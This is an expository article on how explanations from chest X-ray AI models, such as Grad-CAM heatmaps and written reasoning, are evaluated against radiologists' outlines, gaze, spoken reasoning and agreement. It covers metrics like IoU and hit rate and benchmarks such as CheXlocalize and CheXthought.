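# Testing explanations of X-ray models against radiologists' own reasoning

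## What is being tested: model explanations and the three levels of evaluation

Software that analyses chest X-rays often gives an explanation with its answer, such as a coloured overlay, a comparable case or a few sentences of reasoning. Application-level evaluation tests that explanation with the experts who would use it, on their real task. For chest X-rays, this means showing the explanation to radiologists, or other clinicians who read such images, while they work towards a diagnosis. The method belongs to interpretability research, the part of machine learning that aims to make a model's behaviour understandable to people.

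A typical case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall, the lung falls away from the wall, and the patient can die. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes that the American College of Radiology recommends telling the treating clinicians within minutes. Since 2023, doctors at the University of Tokyo Hospital have used CXR-AID, a commercial program that looks for pneumothorax and two other kinds of abnormality. When it detects something, it lays a heatmap over the X-ray, with colours marking the regions that matter to the output. The heatmap doesn't show which type of abnormality the program found.

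Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, compared these heatmaps with CT scans, which show the air directly. In one patient, the program had highlighted a fold of skin, and the CT showed no air there. Skin folds accounted for 10 of the 19 false alarms. Another patient had a large pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The heatmap covered the right part of the lung but did not separate the pocket of air from the opacity around it, and the specialists counted the case as a miss. A radiologist who sees such a highlight has to decide whether what lies under it justifies diagnosing a pneumothorax.

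*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides radiologists' route to that decision into four stages: detection (something here may matter), recognition (it is a sign of disease), discrimination (it is this type of lesion) and diagnosis. Experts seem to begin with the image as a whole. Research cited in *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* found that they can identify an abnormal image in about a quarter of a second, and this first impression then guides a closer look at suspicious areas. Teachers recommend a more orderly search that starts at the base of the right lung, covers the right lung and then the left, and goes over both again to compare the sides. Experts typically search more freely, and Waite and colleagues found little evidence that the taught order improves diagnosis.

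For pneumothorax, a radiologist looks for the thin line of the visceral pleura, the lung's outer lining, separated from the chest wall. In a patient lying flat, the air may instead collect at the base of the lung and deepen the angle there, which radiologists call the deep sulcus sign. A radiologist's reason therefore includes a location, an appearance and often a comparison with the other lung, while a highlight gives only the location.

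### Forms of explanation

Heatmaps are the most common form in radiology, and Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid recording where in the image its pattern occurs. The method has four steps:

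1. Run the X-ray through the network and take the raw score *y* for one finding, say pneumothorax.
2. Go back to the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient there: how much *y* would change with a small change in each cell of each feature map *Aᵏ*.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* cells of each map. This gives the map a single weight, αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏ*ᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results together and replace negative values with zero: *L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*Aᵏ*). Stretch the resulting grid over the X-ray as colours.

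The last step discards negative values because they probably belong to some other class. The resulting heatmap is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide each cell would be 2.5 centimetres across, many times the width of a pleural line. Other heatmap methods trace the gradient back to single pixels. *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes others that alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. These need no access to the inside of the model, so they are easier to apply to commercial products.

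An explanation can also be another image. Some systems retrieve similar past cases. A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the patient's X-ray, altered until the model's answer changes, so the reader can see what would have had to be different.

Concept-based methods explain a model in terms that radiologists already use, such as the spiculation (spiky outline) of a lung nodule. In the best-known version, a researcher collects images that show the concept and images that do not, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups by their representations inside the network. The researcher can then calculate the fraction of cases in which shifting an image's representation towards the concept raises the model's score for a disease.

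Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can write out step-by-step reasoning towards an answer, called a chain of thought. This comes closest to how one radiologist would explain a case to another. But *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) warns that such text may be a rationalisation, describing a believable path to the answer that the model did not take.

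### Three levels of evaluation

For years researchers mostly produced explanations without testing them. Durak and colleagues cite a review of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, in which 179 studies used an explanation method and only one formally measured the quality of the explanations. The usual framework for such tests comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

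**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without a human experiment. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on X-rays showing pneumothorax or pneumonia. It measured how well the bright pixels coincided with outlines of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pneumothorax, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224. An average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142, and a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404.

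They then replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A heatmap that depends on what the model has learned should become unrecognizable. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did, but those from XRAI, which had been the best at finding the disease, did not change enough to pass.

**Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and a simplified task, and the people need not be experts. *GANterfactual*, a study named after its method for making counterfactual images, tested 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays and predicted whether a classifier would label them as pneumonia. One group was given counterfactual images, and the other two were each given a different kind of heatmap. The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's output about one and a half standard deviations better than either heatmap group.

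In a pilot, participants tended to project their own reasoning onto the model, so the main study asked people to give their own diagnosis before predicting the model's answer. The result may not hold for radiologists and needs further testing with them. The images exaggerated the changes so that lay people could see them, and according to the study, experts might find them overdone.

**Application-grounded evaluation**, also called application-level evaluation, requires real experts and a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow two kinds of expert experiment. In one, the experts do the exact task. Nakamura and colleagues came close to this with six intensive-care doctors, three specialists and three residents. Each doctor looked at an X-ray, recorded whether it showed a pneumothorax, then saw the heatmap and recorded a final diagnosis. With the heatmaps, residents found 57.3% of the pneumothoraces,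 up from 46.8%. The specialists found hardly any more, but correctly identified 95.6% of the healthy sides, up from 90.9%.

The other kind gives experts a simpler or partial task, which shortens the experiment and makes it easier to find volunteers. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), for example, two radiologists saw 240 positive predictions by a classifier, half of them wrong, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each prediction was correct. They saw every prediction twice, once with conventional heatmaps and once with an animated counterfactual. The counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average. Their confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant. Radiologists judge predictions when they use such software, but they also search the image and reach a diagnosis,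 which this task left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's baseline for both kinds of experiment is how well explanations produced by humans help other humans with the task. On a chest X-ray, one radiologist might mark the pleural line or write a sentence about it, and a second radiologist would read the image with that help. Without this comparison, a disappointing result could mean either that the model's explanation is poor or that even a colleague's explanation would not help with the task. Neither the Tokyo study nor the counterfactual study included this comparison.

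Doshi-Velez and Kim see value in all three levels, but they argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help doctors diagnose should therefore test doctors on diagnosis or a very similar task. A formal measure is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people need, and it is in doubt whether the formal measures used for X-ray heatmaps do.

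### Plausibility, faithfulness and shortcuts

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility, which is how right it looks to an expert, or by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflate the two. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, but does not guarantee that the text is connected to how the model made its decision.

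The difference matters most when a model has learned a shortcut, a cue that often appears alongside a disease in the data but isn't a sign of it. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) measured how tubes affect detection, using the probability that an algorithm scores a random X-ray with pneumothorax above a random one without (0.5 is guessing). For one algorithm, this probability was 0.767 when the patients with a one-sided pneumothorax had tubes and 0.601 when they did not.

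For a later version, annotators outlined the detached pleura in every positive training image, and the gap narrowed (0.892 against 0.831). That version was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

If a model relies on the chest tube, and a patient's X-ray shows both a tube and a clear pleural line, a heatmap centred on the tube would be faithful but implausible. The radiologist would object to it, but would learn from it that the model relies on the tube. If the heatmap were centred on the pleural line instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist would approve of it with no warning that the model may miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no tube yet. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying case, since nobody can tell such an explanation from a faithful one by looking. Implausible explanations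 make it possible to discover this kind of problem, and in the counterfactual study, one of the two radiologists came to suspect that the classifier was using the chest tube.

### Three questions under one name

"Validating" an explanation can therefore mean answering any of three questions, and each calls for different evidence.

*Does the explanation improve the expert's work?* Only an experiment with experts can answer this, and it has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the program's answer. The doctors in Tokyo went from no software to software that gave them both an answer and a heatmap, so their improvement may have come entirely from the answer.

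One level of evaluation tests whether the explanation matches the model. This test concerns only the software, so it doesn't require a radiologist. Researchers can randomise the model's weights, as Arun and colleagues did, or they can hide the regions that an explanation relies on and check whether the output changes. *WeNLEX* (2026), a method for generating written explanations of chest X-ray classifications, takes the second approach. Another model locates the written explanation's evidence in the image, and the test hides that evidence. The study scores plausibility separately.

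*Does the explanation match expert reasoning?* A match is evidence of plausibility, but it does not prove faithfulness, and its practical value depends on the situation. A heatmap that marks what the radiologist has already seen may add nothing, while one that marks a chest tube may be very useful because it could reveal that the model is relying on the tube instead of signs of disease. To measure the match, researchers need a record of where radiologists looked, what they marked and how they reached a diagnosis.

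## Recording how radiologists reason about an image

Researchers can collect radiologists' written reports and track their eyes. They can also ask radiologists to outline what they find on the image, think aloud, or trace a cursor over the image while they speak. Each method captures a different part of the reasoning, so a model's explanation may match one record of a case but not another.

### Outlines, boxes and written reports

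An outline or box marks where a radiologist sees disease, and it is easy to compare with a heatmap because both are regions of the same image. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), five chest radiologists drew an ellipse around each abnormality and rated their certainty on a five-point scale from "unlikely" (under 10%) to "consistent with" (over 90%). If one shadow could indicate either of two conditions, the radiologist gave the ellipse both labels.

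An ellipse still leaves out what made the radiologist suspicious and which alternatives they rejected. It also leaves out most of the search. For example, a radiologist who checks the edges of both lungs and rules out a pneumothorax doesn't draw an ellipse.

Written reports are far more numerous, with more than 227,000 in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. But a report is a summary, written to tell another doctor what the image shows. In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked with three physicians on a display for AI readings of chest X-rays and identified three levels of information. *Examination* is the part of the image to look at, *observation* is what appears there, such as fluid around the lung, and *impression* is what the observations suggest, such as heart failure. A report gives observations and impressions but includes little about the examination or how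 the radiologist got from one level to the next.

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) add in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* that radiologists do not always report normal findings, even though they routinely check for them. Some also work from templates and dictate only small parts of the report, so a sentence in it may reflect the template more than the image.

Radiologists also choose what to tell other doctors based on what those doctors need. Xie and colleagues surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for imaging. Both groups said the most common way to explain a result was to compare the image with the patient's earlier images or with another type of scan. Eighteen participants mentioned differential diagnoses, meaning other diseases that could explain the same findings.

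These reasons often come from outside the X-ray. *CheXplain* calls them "justification" and uses "explanation" for how a result follows from the image itself. It found that radiologists tended to want explanation, such as marks on the image, while referring physicians cared more about justification. The evidence for this difference is weak, because only three physicians took part in the design stage and six in the final test. Still, a model given only one X-ray cannot provide the reason that both groups in the survey named most often.

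### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) and the jumps between them. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used a camera below the screen to measure the radiologists' eye position 1,000 times a second while they dictated their reports. Software timestamped each word so the researchers could match the speech to the gaze. The dataset, REFLACX, has 3,032 of these recordings, covering 2,616 X-rays.

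Radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it, but their gaze was only a rough guide to where the disease was. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues turned the fixations on each X-ray into a heatmap and correlated it with the ellipses that the same radiologist drew afterwards. The average correlation was 0.380. An average gaze map, built from all the readings and fitted to each patient's chest, correlated at 0.326, so much of the match came from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray.

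Lee and colleagues used these recordings to train GazeX, a vision-language model that learns to follow radiologists' gaze. They first compared the five radiologists' gaze on 41 images that all of them had read. All five spent the most time on the lungs and heart. When the finding was a pneumothorax, they concentrated on the top and outer edges of the lungs, where it typically shows. Their gaze paths correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Lee and colleagues describe this as consistent behaviour, though correlations of that size mean one radiologist's path accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's.

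Even a perfect recording of gaze would not be a record of reasons. A long look at the top of the lung may end in "pneumothorax" or in "no pneumothorax", and the fixations could be identical. Nor does a fixation show what the radiologist was looking for. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, tried to label each fixation in REFLACX and an older dataset with the finding it served, and had to choose between three assumptions:

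- Radiologists look for everything at once. Every fixation before the sentence about a pneumothorax then counts as a search for pneumothorax, and also for every other finding that the radiologist names later.
- Radiologists work through a mental checklist, so each finding has its own stretch of time.
- Radiologists scan the whole image for a few seconds, then search for one finding at a time.

Pham and colleagues could not rule out any of the three assumptions, so they made a separate set of labels for each. Depending on the assumption, a fixation two seconds into a reading may belong to several diseases, to one, or to a general scan.

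Gaze also changes with the task. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) showed 16 radiologists 60 chest X-rays, half of them generated by AI. The radiologists first diagnosed each image, then saw the images again about ten days later and judged whether each was real. They averaged 75.5 fixations over 26.5 seconds per image when diagnosing, and 26.8 fixations over 8.9 seconds when judging authenticity. Fixations lasted about 0.27 seconds in both tasks. Having seen the images before may have sped up the second task.

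Because of the equipment, the radiologists in REFLACX had to keep their heads within a small area, and they said they tired faster than usual. They saw one frontal X-ray on one screen, without the patient's history or earlier images, so they could not make the comparisons that doctors in the *CheXplain* survey named as the most common explanation.

### Spoken reasoning and cursor marks

By thinking aloud, radiologists can state what they suspect, the evidence for it and the alternatives, which gaze recordings don't capture. They can report only what they can put into words. An expert's first impression forms too fast to narrate, so a spoken account of it must be a reconstruction. Speech alone also leaves locations vague, since "the right upper lung" covers a large area.

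In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) addressed the vagueness by having radiologists move a cursor over the image as they talked. They recruited 501 people in 71 countries through professional societies, hospitals and training programmes. Of these, 222 were attending or staff radiologists, 47 fellows in advanced training and 232 residents, all at least in their second year after medical school.

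The images came from CheXpert Plus, a public collection of X-rays with their original reports. The platform assigned cases at random but gave all of a patient's images to the same person, in date order. Participants opened each X-ray in a web browser, where they could zoom and adjust the contrast as they would at work. They said aloud what they saw, what they suspected and how sure they were, and dragged the cursor over the area they were discussing. Software transcribed the speech, numbered the cursor marks and linked each mark to the words that went with it.

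Headings reminded participants to cover the main parts of clinical reasoning, and participants corrected their own transcripts before submitting them. They could speak in their native language. If they gave no English version, an AI model translated the recording and a native speaker checked the translation. The platform rejected empty or incomplete entries, and a panel of 20 attending radiologists reviewed the rest.

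This produced 103,592 reasoning traces on 50,312 X-rays, with 6.6 million cursor positions. The median trace had 117 words and 66 positions. Images had just over two readers on average, though some had as many as 36.

The cursor shows what a radiologist chose to point out, so it is closer to a reason than gaze is. It doesn't record quick glances or anything the radiologist noticed but didn't mention. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they add that their headings may have made the accounts less varied than natural reasoning.

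A bigger problem is that the original report became available in a side panel after about two minutes. Sharma and colleagues wanted to imitate clinical practice, where radiologists form their own impression and then consult colleagues or earlier reports. But at least three quarters of the traces took two and a half minutes or longer, so most participants could read the report before they finished. A trace may therefore mix a radiologist's own reasoning with reasons they found afterwards to support someone else's conclusion.

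The traces do capture the use of information from outside the image. Where a history or other clinical context was available, participants referred to it in 54.9% of traces. For pneumothorax, traces that mentioned context matched the original report more often, by 16 percentage points. Some of that advantage may come from easier cases. When Sharma and colleagues compared people who had read the same image, across all findings, the advantage of using context was only 1.4 points. Context helped on 29.4% of those images and hurt on 26.7%.

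### Three search patterns

To study how radiologists searched, Sharma and colleagues divided each X-ray into 16 zones and followed the cursor from one to the next. Participants most often started near the top of the chest, beside the midline. They usually did not reach the outer zones until they were 40 to 48% of the way through their marks. A clustering algorithm then sorted the traces into three groups, using features such as the length of the path, the area covered and how often the cursor went back.

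| Search pattern | Share of traces | Average zones visited, of 16 | Concordance with the original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: reaches furthest towards the edges of the lungs | 35.5% | 11.7 | 78.2% |
| Central: moves up and down the middle of the chest | 32.3% | 10.0 | 73.6% |
| Narrow: stays in a small central region | 32.2% | 6.4 | 68.3% |

The data cannot establish that a broad search finds more disease, though this would make sense for pneumothorax, since the air often gathers at the outer edge. Concordance here means agreement with a report by one radiologist, who may have been wrong. Nobody assigned participants to a pattern, and they will move the cursor over more zones when an X-ray shows disease in several places. People who took longer could also both cover more of the image and consult the report. The association is weak in any case (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). The three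 patterns may not even be distinct habits, because the k-means algorithm produces as many groups as researchers specify.

The same caution applies to a stranger result. Participants matched the report 39.7% of the time when they marked a pneumothorax among their first four cursor positions, and 72.4% of the time when they marked it later. They may have matched it more often later because they searched carefully, or because the report was open for some of those marks.

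The patterns matter when testing a heatmap, even if their cause is unclear. A heatmap with one bright spot will resemble a narrow trace more than a broad trace of the same image, regardless of what the model used to reach its output.

### How far radiologists agree

Raw agreement between readers can mislead. Two radiologists who rarely report a disease will agree on most images simply because both leave it out. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the agreement observed and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the readers report the finding, then

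κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists read 100 X-rays and each reports a pneumothorax on 10 of them. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite agreeing on 90% of the X-rays, they both report a pneumothorax on only 5 of the 15 where at least one of them does.

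Sharma and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of readers, on 22,712 images. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had used it on two earlier rounds, in which all five of their radiologists read the same 59 X-rays and then the same 50.

| Finding | Sharma and colleagues | Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
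| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 | 0.53 | – |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | – | – |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | – | – |

In CheXthought, agreement was nearly perfect on findings with an unmistakable appearance and poor on pneumonia. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to vague definitions. "Lung opacity" can refer to many kinds of pale area, and calling such an area pneumonia is an interpretation that often depends on more than the image. Rarity is a poor explanation, because agreement reached 0.70 on fractures, which are also rare.

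The much lower figures from REFLACX suggest that CheXthought's are somewhat high. Each of the REFLACX rounds had only three X-rays on which at least two radiologists marked a pneumothorax, so those two values are very uncertain. But the REFLACX radiologists also worked without a history or a report, whereas everyone who read a given image in CheXthought could open the same report, which would make their answers more alike. Only 55.4% of the traces named a pneumothorax when the report did, so the readers did not simply copy it.

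Discussion did not reliably produce agreement either. Between the two rounds, the REFLACX radiologists talked through five of their worst disagreements and received written instructions for labelling. Kappa then rose for consolidation and fell for edema, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Radiologists who agree on a finding may still reason differently about it. Sharma and colleagues compared pairs of radiologists' accounts of the same image, using a language model that scores similarity of meaning, so that two phrases can match without sharing words. The mean score was 0.350, where identical texts would score 1. Radiologists differed in the order in which they described things, the amount of detail, the alternatives they raised and their style. It is hard to tell from this score how much of the difference is style and how much is reasoning. The score would be easier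 to interpret alongside one for accounts of two different images. The radiologists' cursor marks overlapped moderately.

Radiologists often reason differently about the same image, so a model has no single expert account to match. Two radiologists may both diagnose a pneumothorax, one after noticing the pleural line at once and the other after comparing the two lungs zone by zone. With pneumonia, they may even disagree on the diagnosis. If a study compares a model's chain of thought with one radiologist's account, the score will depend partly on which radiologist read the image.

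### A consensus or the spread of opinions

Many studies deal with disagreement by merging the radiologists' findings into one reference. Lee and colleagues counted a finding as true if most of their five radiologists described it. GazeX found almost as many of these findings as three of the radiologists did, and more than a fourth radiologist did. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, since each of them had a vote in the reference.

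Under a majority vote, a minority opinion also counts as an error. In one case, only one radiologist reported an opacity behind the heart, and GazeX reported it too. Lee and colleagues present this as a strength of the model because it picked up something the other radiologists had left out, but their own majority rule would count it as a false alarm.

When several readers score an image on a graded scale, researchers can combine the scores by taking the median. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used the median for the severity of lung disease, which three or eight readers had scored from 0 to 3. Reasoning has no obvious median, because the average of two search paths may be a path that neither radiologist took, and a merged account can contain steps that nobody would have put together.

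Pooling can still be useful when the aim is to train a model. Kittisut and colleagues recorded the gaze of eight experts on the same 80 X-rays, blacked out the areas that the experts had not looked at, and trained classifiers on what remained. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. One expert's gaze raised the score by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Gaze from three to eight experts raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 points. One expert's gaze covered about a fifth of the image and all eight together covered 45%, so pooling added areas that any one expert had skipped. The larger groups also supplied more training images, which may account for part of the gain. On one of two outside datasets, none of the groups produced a significant improvement.

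The alternative is to keep every reader's answer. Sharma and colleagues calculated the share of readers who disagreed about each finding and trained a model to predict it from the image. Disagreement averaged 31.8% on 300 test images, and the model predicted 36.0%. A prediction like this could warn a doctor that a case is contentious, which a majority label would hide. But measuring the spread of opinion takes many readers, and CheXthought typically has only two per image, who can only agree or disagree.

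A single reference standard makes sense for judging whether a patient has a pneumothorax, because that question has a right answer and a CT scan can often settle it. For the reasoning behind the diagnosis, it is safer to keep the radiologists' accounts separate, compare the model with each radiologist, and compare the radiologists with one another in the same way. If a model differs from a radiologist no more than a second radiologist does, its explanation is within the range of expert practice. A larger difference needs a closer look, and averaging the accounts would make it harder to see where the model departed from them.

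## Scoring the overlap between heatmaps and radiologists' marks

The most direct way to compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline or box is to lay both over the same X-ray and measure how much they overlap. The calculation is short, but its result depends on several choices unrelated to the model's accuracy.

### From heatmap to score

A heatmap gives every pixel a value, while an outline only separates inside from outside. Researchers therefore turn the heatmap into a region as well:

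1. Produce the heatmap for one finding, say pneumothorax, at the size of the X-ray.
2. Rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. Researchers may tune the threshold on a separate set of images or use Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones.
4. Count the pixels in the highlighted region *H*, in the radiologist's outline *R*, and in the overlap between them.

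These counts give three measures:

- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover together, |*H* ∩ *R*| / |*H* ∪ *R*|. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't touch score 0.
- **Recall** is the share of the outline that the heatmap covers, |*H* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.
- **Precision** is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the outline, |*H* ∩ *R*| / |*H*|.

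**Hit rate** is the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies inside the radiologist's outline. It needs no threshold. Many papers call this test the pointing game.

Suppose a radiologist outlines 400 pixels and the heatmap highlights 1,000, of which 300 lie inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 400 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,100, or about 0.27. Recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.30. If the hottest point is one of the 300 shared pixels, the heatmap counts as a hit, so a paper could report it as a poor match or as a success, depending on the metric.

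Now raise the threshold until only 500 pixels remain, 250 of them inside the outline:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pixels inside the outline | 300 | 250 |
| IoU | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hottest point | Same | Same |

The IoU has risen by about two fifths, although the model and its heatmap are unchanged.

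Much of this comes from size alone. If the highlighted region is ρ times as large as the outline, the IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is 2.5 at the lower threshold, so even a region that covered the whole outline would score only 0.40. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this size difference on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection in which radiologists drew boxes around some of the findings. Boxes made from Grad-CAM heatmaps typically had 2.8 times the area of the radiologist's box, and a box of that size cannot score above about 0.36. A low IoU may therefore show mainly that the heatmap is blurry.

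A heatmap often breaks into several pieces at the threshold, so a researcher who draws a box around it must also decide which pieces to enclose. Qiu found that changing either this rule or the threshold could shift a result by more than most of the differences that papers report between heatmap methods. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same threshold and the same rule for drawing boxes.

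### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Even with fixed rules, an IoU of 0.3 means little without radiologists' scores to compare it with. CheXlocalize, released in 2022, supplied those scores for ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Later studies have reused them; *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), for example, uses the benchmark's scores for radiologists and Grad-CAM as a comparison for language models that accept images.

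The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding, and their outlines became the reference standard. A separate group of three radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference standard are the human benchmark.

The benchmark's creators tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation and Occlusion. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists in detail.

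| Grad-CAM compared with the three radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 5 findings | 7 findings |
| No significant difference | 3 findings | 3 findings |
| Significantly better | 2 findings | None |
| Average shortfall, relative to the radiologists' score | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Largest shortfall (lung lesions) | 76.2% | 65.9% |

A model can classify a finding well and still produce a poor heatmap for it. In detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random one without in 96.9% of comparisons. But its heatmaps for devices had an average IoU of only 0.163, and the hottest point lay on a device in 35.5% of cases.

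Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on only two findings, atelectasis and consolidation. For consolidation, its IoU was more than twice theirs. This probably reflects the outlines more than the quality of the heatmaps. Consolidation often has no clear edge, so two careful radiologists may draw quite different borders, while a large blurred region is likely to include part of any border. Grad-CAM had no such advantage on hit rate, which ignores borders.

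The comparison covered only the location of findings, not diagnosis. The researchers scored Grad-CAM on X-rays where the network had also found the disease, so that its missed diagnoses would not count against the heatmaps. They also told the three radiologists which findings were present.

Size and shape explained much of the variation. In separate regressions, the largest examples of a finding had an IoU 0.57 higher than the smallest, the most elongated scored 0.43 lower than the least elongated, and the least rectangular scored 0.26 lower than the most rectangular. This puts pneumothorax at a disadvantage, because it is often only a thin rim of air that Grad-CAM's grid is probably too coarse to outline.

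Heatmaps also overlapped better with the outlines when the model was more confident. The rank correlation was 0.285 across all findings (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.734 for pneumothorax, though the latter was based on only 11 examples. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method. When the model's confidence was below a cutoff, the researchers replaced its highlighted region with an empty one, so every missed finding had both low confidence and an IoU of zero. When they used hits instead, and only on X-rays where the model had found the disease, higher confidence went with better localization for four of the ten findings, so high confidence is a weak reason to trust a particular heatmap.

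A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. The heatmap method may have badly displayed a network's reliance on the diseased area, or it may have correctly displayed the network's reliance on a shortcut.

### Newer models and other hospitals

The gap between heatmaps and radiologists has persisted. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A vision transformer is a newer type of network that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. On 520 CheXlocalize findings, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the points radiologists chose.

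Hit rates varied by hospital and finding. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, the hit rates were 32.7% and 22.4%. DenseNet-121 reached 96.4% for an enlarged heart on the NIH images but only 5.3% for pleural thickening on the Hanoi images. The hottest point of the transformer's heatmap never fell on a pneumothorax in the NIH images.

Those low figures may reflect a mismatch between the transformer and Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the transformer agreed poorly with those from two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. They also compared hit rates on all the annotated findings at Stanford with hit rates on only the findings each model had reported. DenseNet-121 had a higher hit rate on the findings it reported (68.7%, against 54.1% on all findings), but the transformer had a lower one (15.1% against 36.8%). Scoring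 only the diseases a model found, as CheXlocalize does, can therefore raise one model's hit rate and lower another's.

Vision-language models trained on X-rays paired with reports show similarly uneven results. *AlphaRAD* (2026) gives hit rates for several of them on CheXlocalize, and *XBench* (2025) does the same on ChestX-ray14. The table shows three of these models, which are older than models that write out their reasoning.

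| Hit rate (%) | MedKLIP, CheXlocalize | MAVL, CheXlocalize | MedKLIP, ChestX-ray14 | KAD, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 64.0 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Atelectasis | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Pleural effusion | 25.8 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 47.7 |
| Pneumothorax | 20.0 | 20.0 | 25.5 | 17.4 |
| Lung lesion (CheXlocalize) or nodule (ChestX-ray14) | 7.1 | 21.4 | 11.4 | 17.7 |

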